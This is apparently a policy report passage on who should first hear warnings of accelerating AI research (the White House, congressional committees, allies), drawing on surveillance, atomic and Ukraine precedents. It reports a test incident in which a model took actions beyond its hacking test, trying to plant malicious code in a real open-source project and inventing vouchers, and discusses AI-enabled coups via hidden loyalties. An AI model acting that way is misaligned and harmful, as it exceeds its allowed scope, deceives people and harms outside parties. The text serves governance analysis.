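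The affected department heard first, then the White House, then the public, all within about two days. The case shows that a White House body can hear before the public without keeping the matter secret, because the Force itself demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". But openness did the government little harm here, since the department had not processed any of the applications and the embarrassment fell mostly on Anthropic. The government might have more reason to withhold evidence of AI acceleration, which could contain technical secrets and might call for a decision that the president would rather avoid.

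There is no public evidence that the Force wants to be warned when AI development speeds up. It asks for reports of incidents, and a company whose research is speeding up may not have had one.

Clayton has also publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown, the most obvious response to an acceleration warning. When Amodei called for one in September, Clayton said no American should think it "a good strategy", and he later told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An official with those views could take such a warning as a reason to go faster.

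### The case for telling the executive first

The simplest argument for telling the executive first is that it can act quickly. If AI progress became ten times faster, AI would advance as much during a month of deliberation as it now does in about ten months. Legislatures and international bodies rarely decide anything in a month, while the Commerce Department's June order took about a day.

The executive also has authority that no company has. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate moving people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and defences. A developer can move its own staff and computing power, but it cannot make its competitors follow. A government can offer money, change export rules or negotiate with a rival state.

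Secure handling matters because the evidence is valuable. Automated research makes a company's methods and model weights more attractive to foreign spies, and the agencies that track those spies are in the executive branch. Intelligence agencies may also be able to tell whether a Chinese laboratory shows the same acceleration, which a president would want to know before asking American companies to slow down. IFP recommends expanding such intelligence work, which suggests that the government cannot yet rely on it.

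These arguments are reasons to tell some part of the executive early, but not to tell the president's office alone. A White House official who receives an unverified claim of acceleration has to guess whether it is true or ask the testing centre, and asking uses up some of the time saved by going straight to the White House. Whoever holds the evidence could avoid this by sending it to a senior official and the testing centre on the same day.

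### Can the testing centre give honest advice?

That plan depends on the centre's staff being free to report what they find, and events in 2026 have made that freedom less certain. In April, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

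Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

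Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and neither shows that anyone has changed a finding. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Closeness to the White House is not necessarily the problem. IFP also wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, but with autonomy and the freedom to advise the whole government. The end of publication worries more people outside government because it removes their means of checking. The federal road-safety agency publishes its crash-test results, so a manufacturer's friends in Washington cannot easily hide a bad one. If CAISSI confirmed an acceleration warning today and the White House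 ignored it, the public might never find out.

The history of the June order adds to the concern about capture. A few technology leaders persuaded the president to cancel a signing overnight, and the next version gave the government a third as much time with new models. Lennett reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted". Sacks now advises the Super Intelligence Force from outside government. Industry advice is often useful, and the shorter period may have been better policy. Still, a holder should expect companies with a stake in the outcome to be able to reach the president too.

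### The risk of concentrated power

A more serious objection is that early knowledge could help a few people take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, makes this argument. Anyone trying to seize a state has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but sufficiently advanced AI could make them unnecessary.

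The paper describes three ways AI might make a coup possible. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government or army later adopts. Or a small group in a company or government could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

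A warning does not give an official any of these abilities, but Executive Order 14409 links early notice with early access to the model and a say in who receives it next. Today, 30 days with a model that others lack is a modest advantage. If AI were advancing ten times faster, the same 30 days could put its users almost a year ahead by today's standards. Exclusive access would therefore be most valuable if the warning were correct.

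The argument concerns systems more capable than any that exist today, and it assumes that officials would be willing to break the law and that courts, soldiers and voters would fail to stop them. It is not evidence of whether any particular government intends a coup. Even a small chance of one matters because a successful coup would be very hard to reverse.

The danger would remain if the government were not told, because the knowledge and the best models would stay with a company's executives, who are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about. Their proposed remedies include giving several parties access to the most advanced systems, auditing those systems for hidden loyalties and strengthening oversight of AI projects. The same reasoning suggests that no office or company should be the only one to know about a warning.

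At least one recipient should therefore be someone the president cannot dismiss. California's Office of Emergency Services meets that condition, but it mainly responds to disasters such as earthquakes and fires, and it has no authority over federal agencies. The closest federal equivalent is Congress.

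## Can legislative intelligence committees hold the executive to account?

The president cannot dismiss a member of Congress, and two of its committees already handle secrets routinely. The Senate and House each created a permanent intelligence committee in the 1970s, after investigators found that the intelligence agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to assassinate foreign leaders. The committees include members of both parties, employ staff with security clearances and help set the agencies' budgets.

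Anyone with evidence that AI research is speeding up might look to the intelligence committees as a check on the White House. But the committees' right to information mostly covers what the government does, and the executive has sometimes briefed them in ways that made oversight nearly impossible.

### What the committees have a right to hear

The U.S. Code requires the president to keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the government's intelligence activities, including significant ones it is planning. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activities. The Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence have a similar duty, and either committee can request material those agencies hold about intelligence activities.

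The committees have no veto, because the law does not require an agency to get their approval before starting an activity. Agencies may give "due regard" to protecting exceptionally sensitive matters when they report, but they cannot refuse to report by arguing that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. An agency can therefore argue about how much detail to give, but it has little legal basis for telling the committees nothing.

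A narrower rule applies to covert action, in which the United States seeks to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve each operation in a written finding and normally report it to both committees before it begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight. Congress created this exception in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

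By custom, presidents have sometimes told even fewer people, usually just the chair and senior minority member of each committee. No statute provides for this group, known as the Gang of Four. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described some past notifications as oral and often cursory, with only one or two senior staff members present besides the committees' leaders.

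### Does this duty cover a company's AI research?

The U.S. Code's duty to inform the congressional intelligence committees mostly does not extend to private companies' AI development. It covers intelligence activities that a government body is responsible for, engages in or has someone carry out on its behalf. When Anthropic or OpenAI uses its own models to build better ones, that work fits none of these descriptions, so neither company has a duty under this law to tell the committees anything. The Commerce Department also has no clear duty to pass on to them what a company tells its AI testing centre.

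The committees have a stronger legal right to hear about an acceleration at a foreign laboratory than at an American one. If an American intelligence agency learned that a Chinese company had automated most of its research, that would be foreign intelligence, and the committees would have a strong claim to it.

The NSA falls in between, because it now tests American models for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. The committees could argue that a test run by an intelligence agency is an intelligence activity, and the agency could reply that it is helping to secure computer systems. The agency would be unwise to refuse a request from the committees that authorise its budget, but the committees would have to know what to ask for.

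Jay Clayton's two jobs raise a similar problem. As Director of National Intelligence, he must keep the committees informed about intelligence activities. As head of the Super Intelligence Force, he also receives companies' reports of AI incidents, which may not count as intelligence.

The Gang of Eight rule is even less relevant to a warning, since a company's research is not a covert action, but it could apply to the government's response. If a president responded to a warning by secretly sabotaging a foreign laboratory's computers, the law would allow the White House to tell only eight members of Congress at first.

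### The surveillance programme of 2001

The best-known test of secret briefings began in October 2001. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept, without a court order, some international calls and emails of people in the United States. The agency also collected records of phone and internet use in bulk. The public did not learn of the programme until the New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005.

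The NSA's director briefed the chair and senior minority member of each congressional intelligence committee on 25 October 2001, about three weeks after the programme began. More than a dozen briefings followed before the newspaper's story, mostly for people in those four positions, and most other committee members were not told about the programme.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended one of these briefings on 17 July 2003. Afterwards he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not show the letter to a typist. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that the security restrictions prevented him from consulting his staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities".

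Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices so that he could later prove what he had said. (The cryptographic hashes that Anthropic published for unfixed software flaws serve much the same purpose.) He released the letter in December 2005, once the programme was public.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness" is not one of them. His criticism is partly fair, because Rockefeller could have asked for a closed session of the Senate, held up nominations or tried to cut the NSA's budget. But he would have had to persuade colleagues to support him without telling most of them why.

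The briefings also helped the administration defend itself. After the programme became public, Bush pointed out that congressional leaders had been briefed on it more than a dozen times. But Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2001, remembered being told about a change in technology, not about a decision to bypass the courts. Because the briefings were oral and left no shared record, the public could not tell who was right.

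A similar dispute followed a White House meeting in March 2004, when the Justice Department was refusing to certify that the programme was legal. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, later testified that the congressional leaders present had agreed that the programme should continue. Rockefeller and Nancy Pelosi, who had both attended, disputed his account. An AI company or an official could similarly treat a legislator's silence at a briefing as consent.

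The most effective resistance before 2005 came from inside the executive. Bush initially renewed the programme without the Justice Department's approval, but changed parts of it after senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. Officials can therefore be a stronger check than legislators. These officials had lawyers, full access to the facts and a credible threat to resign, all of which Rockefeller lacked.

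Congress as a whole became involved only after the story appeared. The administration briefed the full intelligence committees in May 2006 and brought the surveillance under a secret court's supervision in January 2007. In 2008, Congress passed a law that authorised much of it, with some court oversight, and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits. Most legislators had no chance to decide on the programme while it was secret, but its history does not show that they would have stopped it if they had known more.

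Congress tightened the rules in 2010. A president who limits notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight must now give written reasons and provide all other members of the intelligence committees with a general description. After 180 days, the president must either give them full access or explain why the restriction is still necessary.

These safeguards would have done little to help Rockefeller, because the surveillance programme was mainly intelligence collection rather than covert action. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2006 that the law had probably required the administration to inform the full committees. The administration had treated the programme as too sensitive to share with them.

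Rockefeller had to accept the White House's terms because the White House held the information. An AI company that goes to the committees itself has more control over how it gives a warning. It can ask to brief every member, insist that technical staff attend and leave a written version.

### What a briefed member can say

A legislator who hears a secret has more legal protection than a company employee or civil servant, but less freedom than many people suppose. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution says that members of Congress may not "be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house, so the government cannot prosecute a senator for reading a classified document aloud on the Senate floor or at a committee hearing.

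Senator Mike Gravel tested the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause in 1971 by reading from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings. The Supreme Court held the next year that the clause protected Gravel and an aide for what they did at the meeting, but did not protect Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. The clause also does not normally cover press interviews or newsletters.

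The clause also does not stop a senator's colleagues from punishing the disclosure. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the intelligence committee in 1976, the Senate's ethics committee investigates unauthorised disclosures and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. A member who loses a seat on the intelligence committee also loses access to later briefings.

The same resolution provides an authorised way to publish a secret. It has several steps.

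1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the information is classified and the executive wants to keep it secret, the committee notifies the Senate's leaders and the president.
3. The committee may publish after five days, unless the president objects personally and in writing, certifying that the danger to the country outweighs the public interest.
4. If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and makes the final decision.

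The Senate can overrule a president's decision to keep information secret, but senators have been very reluctant to use this power. When the Senate intelligence committee wanted to publish its findings on the CIA's torture of prisoners, it voted in April 2014 to ask the executive to declassify the summary. The committee published it in December, after months of argument over redactions. A delay that long would defeat the purpose of many warnings that AI development is speeding up.

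Committee members who cannot wait for secret information to become public sometimes hint at it. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents to journalists. A hint that AI research was moving faster than the public knew would probably achieve even less, because several companies already say so openly.

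The law also requires the committees to alert their own chamber, or another committee, to any intelligence matter that needs attention. They can use this requirement to bring in the members who write technology laws, without making anything public.

### What Congress heard in 2026

The AI companies have briefed Congress without a legal duty to do so. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that in April the two companies gave separate classified briefings on their new hacking-capable models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic said it briefed congressional staff regularly.

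Axios described the Homeland Security session as one of the first on the cyber threats from the new models. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before announcing Mythos on 7 April, so Congress may have been told after the executive. But the companies' earlier contacts with Congress are mostly private, so some members could have heard sooner.

Members of the committee attended another briefing that week, which showed how someone could use jailbroken models to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". Both are Republicans, which suggests that a vivid demonstration can worry members of the president's own party, although a trend in research is harder to demonstrate.

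Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, showed the risks of retelling a private briefing in public. On 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, he said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test.

Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release. But as the quotation spread online, many people took it to mean that Mythos had attacked the agency. The journalist who quoted Warner explained the missing context on 21 June, ten days after the senator spoke, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The NSA had issued no statement.

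The public learned something important because a senator was willing to talk, but people had no document to check and could easily misread a single sentence. An acceleration figure would be at least as easy to distort, since "twice as fast" might refer to test scores, code or all of a company's research. Whoever holds such a figure and briefs legislators on it should give them a short unclassified text they can quote accurately.

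By August, Warner was asking the executive for basic information. On 3 August, he and four other Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). Three of the five senators, Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, sit on the Intelligence Committee.

The senators complained that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled their dispute "outside of public view". They asked nine questions, including what standards the government used to restrict a model, which officials made the decision, and how a company could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

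They argued that Congress had delegated its power over exports to the executive, so the executive had to keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it used that power. They did not rely on the intelligence laws. Their argument is a good one about export controls, but it would not help much with a warning that AI development was speeding up, if that warning led to no order. None of the nine questions was about the pace of AI research.

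The letter also shows how little the minority party can do. Senators in the minority can ask questions, but they usually cannot issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, without help from the majority. This limit will soon matter less to these five, because Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees from January 2027.

### The intelligence bill for 2027

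The Senate Intelligence Committee had a chance to extend its oversight this year. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that the committee approved in May by 14 votes to 3. The bill has eleven sections on AI, but none would require a company to report that its research was speeding up.

Most of the proposed measures concern the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. For example, the Director of National Intelligence would have to tell the committees about any novel use of AI before an agency deployed it. The NSA would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence about threats with leading AI developers, and offer outside researchers facilities for testing models before release.

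In its accompanying instructions, the committee also asks counterintelligence officials and the FBI to set up a two-way exchange with AI companies, which would volunteer information about foreign spying, theft and sabotage. The committee favours giving AI developers and researchers faster security clearances or one-time permission to hear particular secrets. A company could choose to use these channels to warn that AI development is speeding up, and more of its staff would have someone with a clearance to talk to.

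The committee also wants the Director of National Intelligence to send it a report at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses certain exports of AI technology, or before the United States joins any agreement on AI with a foreign government. The report would give legislators early notice of major decisions, which they now lack, but the requirement might obstruct urgent agreements. A president trying to agree an emergency slowdown with China could not wait 90 days, and the committee mentions no exception for emergencies in its description of the provision.

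The bill would also limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Five Republican senators say in the report that they want to keep the agencies out of purely domestic matters. The change is a sensible protection for Americans' privacy, but it would also make it easier for an official to argue that the pace of research at an American company is outside the intelligence committees' remit.

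### Would a committee on AI do better?

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the danger from automated AI research is urgent enough for Congress to create a committee of members from both houses. Unlike the intelligence committees, it would cover AI companies from the start.

Several Democratic senators have proposed something similar. Ruben Gallego wants a Senate committee with bipartisan leadership and subpoena power, according to *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, a release from his office. He proposed it after a researcher left Anthropic and warned of a rush to build AI systems that improve themselves. John Hickenlooper called for a committee with "power and resources" in a letter published in November (Senator Hickenlooper's office,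 2026), and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement.

Chris Van Hollen, who is running to lead the Senate's Democrats, has promised a joint committee of both houses (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He has an obvious interest in sounding ambitious during a leadership contest, but two candidates for the job now treat AI as a priority, which makes some new arrangement more likely.

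The best argument for these proposals is that a company with a warning would now find responsibility split between several Senate committees. The Commerce Committee oversees the AI testing centre's parent agency, the Banking Committee handles export controls, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA. A single committee on AI could hear all the evidence and demand records from a company that had not volunteered them.

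A broad remit can also divide a committee's attention. At a private House roundtable with AI executives and academics, members asked about pornographic images, military AI systems that refuse orders, the war with Iran and energy use, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, which Representative Min's office republished. Gallego's committee would cover jobs, children, elections, privacy and energy as well as national security. These are all reasonable subjects, but members could easily overlook the pace of AI research while covering them.

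Every option faces a shortage of technical staff. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1974 and closed in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding the office and notes that six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Van Hollen also wants to revive it, independent of the executive. Having technical staff may matter more than the choice of committee. In 2003 Rockefeller had the facts but nobody to help him understand them, and a new committee without engineers would often be in the same position.

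A select committee could be more open than the intelligence committees, because most of its evidence would come from companies and would not be classified. It could question executives in public and hear their trade secrets in private. But if the government classified the evidence, the committee's members would face much the same limits as Senators Warner and Wyden.

Congress can create such a committee without the president's signature, so the White House could not veto it. Senate Republicans could still delay or block it, because ending debate on a contested resolution normally takes 60 votes and Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Once created, the committee would need months to hire staff and get them security clearances.

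In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) prefers a bipartisan commission with members from outside government, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent for building agreement quickly. That commission reported about 20 months after Congress created it. A similar body might design good rules for handling warnings, but it would be too slow to receive an urgent one.

For now, the intelligence committees are better at keeping secrets, but the commerce and science committees have a better claim to oversee the companies. Whoever holds the information could brief both in the same week, giving the sensitive evidence to the intelligence committees and an unclassified account to the others. If the executive then told the intelligence committees something different, they would at least know there was a conflict to investigate.

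The British equivalent is weaker in some respects. The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament and oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ and some intelligence work elsewhere in government. The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition. The committee's core remit does not include UK AISI, which is part of the science department, even though the institute has some of the best technical staff of any government.

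The British committee sends its reports to the prime minister before publication, and the prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work. The prime minister can also delay publication, which can matter just as much. The committee gave Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. Unlike the US Senate, which can vote to overrule a president who wants to keep a secret, the committee cannot overrule a prime minister.

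## When should allied governments be told?

The companies most likely to find that AI research is speeding up are American. Other governments, even close allies, would usually hear about it only if the company or the US government told them. In 2026, several allies waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which suggests they might also face delays in learning about something more sensitive.

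### Why allies have a claim

Allies would face many of the same dangers. A bank in Frankfurt uses much of the same software as a bank in New York, so a new hacking tool would threaten both. A British government spokesperson said in September that AI risks "do not stop at national borders", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

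Allies also control technology that the United States would need for some responses. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. IFP recommends tighter controls on American and allied chip-making equipment, partly to give the United States more time to manage automated research. Dutch or Japanese ministers would find it easier to defend the cost of these controls to their companies if they had seen evidence that AI development was speeding up.

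Some allies can check that evidence. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, and the same doubt applies to METR's figures for Anthropic. AISI measured hacking, not the speed of research, but a president or a company would find it hard to suppress a second measurement made by another government.

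Other countries want this ability too. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that Germany moved in May to set up its own institute and demanded access to Mythos. IFP wants national institutes to work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technology for verifying what AI developers are doing.

### Why a government might make them wait

The most obvious reason to delay telling allies is the risk of leaks. Each government that hears a secret adds officials, contractors and computer systems that spies can target.

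A government may also want something in return for telling its allies. If allies badly want information or access, Washington can trade it for help with export controls or for lighter regulation of American companies. Washington has less to bargain with once everyone has the information, so its negotiators have a reason to hold it back.

The United States may also hesitate to tell allies because it wants to keep its lead, and France and other allies have AI developers of their own. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He says a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

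These are much better reasons for protecting a company's methods than for hiding that its research has sped up. A British minister who learns that research at an American company has doubled in speed cannot use that fact to build a better model. But allies may not believe a conclusion if they cannot see the evidence for it.

### How rules against foreign release can block a warning

American intelligence agencies mark some secrets "NOFORN", meaning that officials may not show them to foreign governments or foreign citizens without permission from the agency that produced them. If an agency put this label on a warning that AI development is speeding up, an American diplomat could not discuss it with a British counterpart, even if both governments would benefit. The agency can approve an exception or write a version for allies, but somebody has to ask, and either option takes time.

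Allies usually cannot pass on the secrets they receive. Under a convention called the third-party rule, a government shares one partner's intelligence with another only if the first partner consents. Britain could therefore know about an acceleration in AI development and be unable to tell Germany.

Export law can also restrict the company. American export controls generally do not cover published information, but they can cover unpublished technical data. Under the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, AISI's British staff would have needed an American licence to test Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Chatham House warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

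A company that tells the US government first and waits a month to tell allied governments may by then need permission to tell them. It could avoid this by briefing an allied testing body on the same day it briefs Washington, before US officials have marked the information as restricted. Those officials might resent that, and a company with large government contracts would have to take their reaction seriously.

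### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April, Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the European Union was largely absent from discussions about the model that month, according to Politico reporting cited by the law firm CMS in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

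The EU had much stronger formal powers. Developers that signed its code of practice, as Anthropic did, must finish assessing a powerful model's risks two weeks before putting it on the European market. Since 2 August, the European Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing to let it evaluate such a model. But CMS found it unclear whether the law applied to a model the developer did not offer in Europe. A company can therefore weaken the EU's legal claim to authority over a model by not offering it there.

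At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing. It would be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic extended access more widely, to organisations it said were based in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia.

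ENISA lost its promised access within days because of the June directive. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

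The directive accounts for only part of this delay. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June, but ENISA waited another ten weeks, and neither side has explained why. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so ENISA lost between a quarter and a half of the time it might have had to prepare.

### The G7 talks on "trusted partners"

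The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, just after the directive. At the opening dinner, delegates discussed a way around it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would get access to advanced American models, according to diplomats quoted by Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

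President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted allies to have broader access to AI tools. The French government saw withholding them as itself a danger, because governments needed them to defend energy, water and health networks (Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026)). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said European access was also in America's interest, since "our financial systems are interconnected" (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)).

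At a closed lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, but nothing binding came of it, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked the group's cyber experts to share more information about advanced models "as appropriate", but did not mention trusted partners. The cyber expert group mostly works on protecting the financial system, so it would be an odd place to send a warning about the pace of AI research, though the channel already exists.

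The directive may have done more lasting damage to trust. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, finds that the directive accelerated the other G7 members' efforts to depend less on American technology, even as they asked for more cooperation. If they succeed, more countries will have advanced AI developers, and any future slowdown will be harder to coordinate.

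### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Financial Times reported that comparable American bodies did get access. It was the first time AISI had not received a major model before launch, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. McBride called the decision "just the start of what is to come". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web.

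The other reading is that this was a one-off decision with a specific cause. On 4 August, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 misbehaved during hacking tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its controls (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026).

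Neither explanation fits perfectly. If the reason was safety during testing, it is unclear why American testers still received the model. Protectionism would not easily explain why AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which was restricted to American organisations. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

Later events favour the second reading and make a complete break unlikely. Anthropic and AISI published parallel analyses of the August incident on 23 October. Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 also has a section on testing by AISI, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show.

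AISI had no power to require companies to give it access to their models. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Because access is voluntary, a company could also withhold its next model if AISI found the first evidence of an acceleration and alerted other governments against the company's wishes.

### Atomic cooperation, 1943 to 1946

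Britain has previously lost access to an American technology it had helped to create. In 1941, a British scientific committee helped persuade American officials that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Americans then built a much larger programme and, by early 1943, had sharply reduced what they told the British.

President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. They agreed that neither government would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or give third parties information about it unless both agreed. British scientists joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944, the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

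The United States and Britain kept their agreements on atomic cooperation secret, and hardly anyone in Congress knew of them when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act stopped American officials from sharing most atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, its sponsor, reportedly told Winston Churchill years later that Congress would not have passed it if senators had seen the Quebec Agreement.

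Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It could also bargain with its claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. In 1948, it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb and part of its uranium claim in return for a limited exchange of information. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

The case shows that a private promise between leaders can fail when a legislature that never heard of it passes a new law. An ally that wants a reliable right to early warning should therefore want Congress to know about the arrangement. The case also supports the American worry about leaks, since Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had already passed secrets to the Soviet Union by the time the United States cut Britain off in 1946.

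The atomic dispute is a weaker guide to how allies would respond to a warning. It was about how to build a bomb, and by 1946 the whole world knew that the bomb worked. Governments also owned the atomic programmes, whereas private companies with foreign staff and customers do most advanced AI research.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. President Joe Biden discussed the evidence with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a summit in Rome in late October. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO allies in November. On 3 December, the Washington Post published details from officials and an intelligence document, including a Russian plan that could involve 175,000 troops. The United States and Britain then released further findings, some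 about pretexts Russia might invent, until Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

Allies therefore had notice about a month before the public did, and almost four months before the war. They used some of that time to prepare sanctions, which they imposed within days of the invasion.

Despite the early notice, only some allies accepted the American conclusion that Russia would invade Ukraine. British officials largely did, but many in France and Germany did not. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Allies also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which made them harder to persuade. Allies who could examine the raw evidence on an AI acceleration would have less reason for such doubts, which is an argument for briefing their AI testing bodies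 before their presidents and prime ministers.

The comparison has limits. Anyone could buy satellite photographs of the Russian troops, and the invasion proved the forecast right. An acceleration in AI development might never be confirmed so clearly. Washington was also exposing a rival's plans, which is politically easier than admitting that an American company may be creating a danger. The warnings did not stop the war, so they are better evidence that allies can prepare together than that disclosure prevents harm.

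### Should China be told?

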